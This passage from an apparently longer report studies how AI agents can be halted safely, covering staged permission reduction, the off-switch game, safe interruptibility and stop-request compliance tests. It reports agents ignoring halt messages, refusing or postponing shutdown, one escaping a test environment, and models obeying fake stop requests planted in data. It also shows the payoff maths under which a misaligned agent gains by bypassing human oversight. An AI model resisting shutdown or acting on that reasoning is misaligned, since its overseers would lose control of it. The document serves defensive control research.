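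The harness also has to enforce the deadline, because agents do not reliably stop when asked. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) proposes a standard halt message that lets an agent complete only the smallest step needed to leave the system in a safe state. In one experiment, agents received this message during a routine server check. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did not stop in any of 40 trials, while Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped 80% of the time. The GPT models never mentioned the message when it came in a command's output, and when it came in the conversation they always acknowledged it but carried on. In a separate test with six models, all 120 runs stopped when the harness ended them, compared with 23% when it only asked. Newer models may comply more often, but a harness that ends the process does not depend on their compliance.

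Designers can get much of the benefit of the third design without its risks by having the agent update a handover note after every batch, before anyone orders a stop. The operator could then revoke the agent's credentials at once, run a prepared procedure and still find out about the 300 records from the note.

### Reducing permissions in stages

OpenAI has told two members of Congress that it is developing "automated shutdown capabilities", according to Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026). The Next Web (2026) reports that the company plans tiered responses, with fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems. As of September, automated alerts went to staff, who paused the activity if they could not confirm within 30 minutes that the alert was false. In that time, the migration agent could copy 9 million records, three-quarters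 of the job.

US lawmakers have also proposed a staged response, from "initial slow down to a full shutdown". According to *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue*, from Rep. Lieu's office, AI companies are not currently required to keep a way to shut down their systems.

*SAFEHARNESS* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a harness that sorts an agent's tools into five tiers by risk and removes them in stages, riskiest first. The last column of the table applies this scheme to the migration, assuming that changes to records count as writing.

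| Level | Tools removed | Effect on the migration agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Works normally |
| 1 | Destructive tools | Cannot delete the old table |
| 2 | Network tools as well | Cannot contact outside services |
| 3 | Tools that execute programs as well | Can still finish the batch and release the lock |
| 4 | Everything except reading | Can report on the job but not repair it |

If a reviewing model classifies an action as unsafe, the level rises by one. If it also identifies an attack, the harness restores the last checkpoint. After several safe actions in a row, such as five, the level falls by one.

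Lin and colleagues tested the system on agents under several kinds of attack and without attacks. For one DeepSeek agent, unsafe behaviour fell from 51.2% to 28.7%, while task completion fell by only one percentage point. In a version where a second agent criticised the first one's actions, completion fell from 86.5% to 77.9%. The tools were simulated, and a language model scored the results. The system also filters inputs and checks individual actions, so these figures do not show how much the staged reduction contributed.

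An orderly shutdown would need different rules for changing levels. Level 3 suits the migration best, because level 4 would leave the lock in place. The harness should move directly to level 3 instead of waiting for three unsafe actions, and the agent's good behavior while winding down should not restore its permissions.

### The off-switch game

Unlike a lorry's brake controller, an AI agent may have a reason to prefer one way of stopping over another, or to avoid stopping at all. It pursues a goal, such as finishing a migration, that it cannot reach after a shutdown.

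Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) analyse this incentive in *The Off-Switch Game*. In their game, a robot can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose an action and let a human allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it is unsure what that is.

Suppose that continuing the migration is worth +10 if the copy is sound and −20 if it is corrupting records, and that the agent considers the copy 60% likely to be sound. Its three options are worth:

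- continuing without asking: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- switching itself off: 0
- deferring to a human who knows whether the copy is sound: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a human who always chooses correctly is never worse for an agent than its other options. Deferring is strictly better whenever the agent thinks its action could turn out either good or bad, because the human will allow the action if it is good and prevent it if it is bad.

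This advantage shrinks as the agent becomes more confident, and a human who makes mistakes can reverse it. If p is the probability that the copy is sound and the human decides wrongly with probability e in either case, deferring is worth

10p(1 − e) − 20(1 − p)e

| Agent's confidence that the copy is sound | Value of continuing | Value of deferring to a perfect human | Deferring is best if the human errs less than |
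|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | Never strictly best |

An agent that is certain of its goal gains nothing by deferring to a human, and loses if the human ever makes a mistake. Sometimes it is right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. But an agent can also be certain and wrong, and making it doubt everything would leave it of little use. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the results to any beliefs the agent might hold and any pattern of human error.

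Deferring can also fail when the agent knows something the human does not. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an agent with a program for deleting files. The program suits either the old or the new version of the user's operating system. Only the agent knows which, and only the user knows which version is running. The table shows the value of running the program in each of the four cases, which are equally likely.

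| User's system | Program for the old version | Program for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | +3 | −5 |
| New version | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks, the user does best by approving only on the new version, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the agent runs old-version programs without asking and asks only about new-version ones, the average payoff is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. Even an agent that shares the user's goals perfectly therefore does better by sometimes not asking.

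Garber and colleagues prove that always deferring is optimal again if the human knows everything the agent knows, or if the agent can tell the human everything it has observed. This result supports the handover note. A partial note is less certain to help, because they also found cases in which limited communication made the best policy defer less.

All these results assume that the agent and the human value the same outcomes. If training instead gives the agent an extra reward b for finishing any copy, sound or corrupt, then finishing a sound copy is worth 10 + b to the agent and finishing a corrupt one is worth b − 20. When b is above 20, the agent prefers finishing even a corrupt copy to stopping, so it does better by bypassing a human who would stop it.

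### Learning from interruptions

Even an agent that starts without such a preference can acquire one from being stopped during training. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), imagine a robot that receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person switches the robot off and carries it in, so it receives no reward. Going outside then has an average reward of 0.5, less than sorting, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its designers wanted it to carry boxes.

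The remedy is to treat the interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour and to use a learning method that ignores such changes. *Q-learning*, a standard method, values a situation by the best action available in it. The best action outside is still to carry a box, so the interruptions do not lower the value of being outside. *Sarsa*, a related method, uses the action the robot actually takes next, even when that action is forced, so it needs modifying.

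The proof requires the robot to keep trying every action in every situation, so interruptions can't be guaranteed early in training. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the idea to several robots that learn together. These results show how to keep interruptions from distorting what an agent learns, but they don't remove a preference for finishing that comes from the task itself. The Q-learning proof also assumes a finite set of situations, which poorly describes a language model working on a company's systems.

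### Why agents keep going

AI agents have interfered with shutdown or monitoring, according to tests and company disclosures through 2026. One explanation is over-persistence, in which training agents to complete difficult tasks also makes them carry on when they should stop. In July 2026, an agent escaped a test environment and breached another company, and OpenAI's report on the incident lists this lesson: "Persistence is valuable, but can amplify misalignment". A second explanation is that an agent avoids shutdown to reach some goal, possibly an unintended one it acquired in training. An agent may also doubt that the order to stop is genuine.

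*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on these explanations. The researchers inserted stop requests into recordings of programming work and asked seven current models to respond. The models could check the request's digital signature, stop, postpone or refuse. In 63,000 trials, the average non-compliance rate ranged from 0.8% to 3.6%, depending on the type of work. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3%, while Qwen 3.8 27B reached 11.7% on command-line tasks.

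Agents fail to comply with stop requests partly because they doubt them. In 38.6% of non-compliant responses on the command-line tasks, the agent called the request suspicious. In a smaller test without signatures, Fable 5 failed to comply 23% of the time on these tasks, compared with zero when it could check signatures. Unsigned requests also make it easy for an outsider to stop an agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32 fake requests planted in data it was reading. Operators should therefore sign their stop requests, whichever wind-down design they use.

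But doubt cannot explain every case, because in recorded conversations with real developers, 60.8% of non-compliant responses came after the model had confirmed the signature. Over-persistence fits some of these better, since in many responses the model put the task first or noted that it was nearly finished. Non-compliance was lowest when the request stated that the task had been cancelled, which left nothing to finish. However, a model's stated reason may not be the real cause, and about half of the non-compliant responses on one set of tasks gave no reason.

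The test also counts every postponement as non-compliance. If the migration agent asked for 30 seconds to release its lock, it would fail, although asking might be the best response. Biyani and colleagues did not test whether agents try to prevent a stop request from being sent, or how they behave when pursuing goals acquired in training.

### Measuring how much say is safe

Researchers could settle much of this by stopping agents partway through the same jobs and applying each of the three designs to identical copies. They should also test prepared procedures combined with a handover note. For each stop, they would record:

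- whether the data was intact and the locks released;
- how long it took until no further action could take effect;
- whether the agent did anything the wind-down did not need;
- how much work people had to do afterwards.

If one design left 90% of jobs in good order and another 80%, about 200 jobs per design would usually be enough to show the difference.

Researchers could test whether the agent's stake affects its choices by keeping the database the same and changing only what the agent stands to lose. They might tell some agents that the task still matters and others that someone has cancelled it. If the best wind-down is the same in both cases but the agents wind down differently, the stake is influencing them.

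Operators could also use the worst-case test suggested earlier for choosers here, by instructing an agent to do as much harm as the time and permission limits allow. If the harness confines it to the current batch, its own lock and a note, the agent might corrupt 10,000 records or leave a false note, but it could not delete the old table. Operators can let the agent write its own wind-down if they can tolerate the worst result. Otherwise, they should tighten the limits or use a prepared procedure. They should also use a prepared procedure if adding a handover note to it leaves jobs in as good a state as the agent's own wind-down does.
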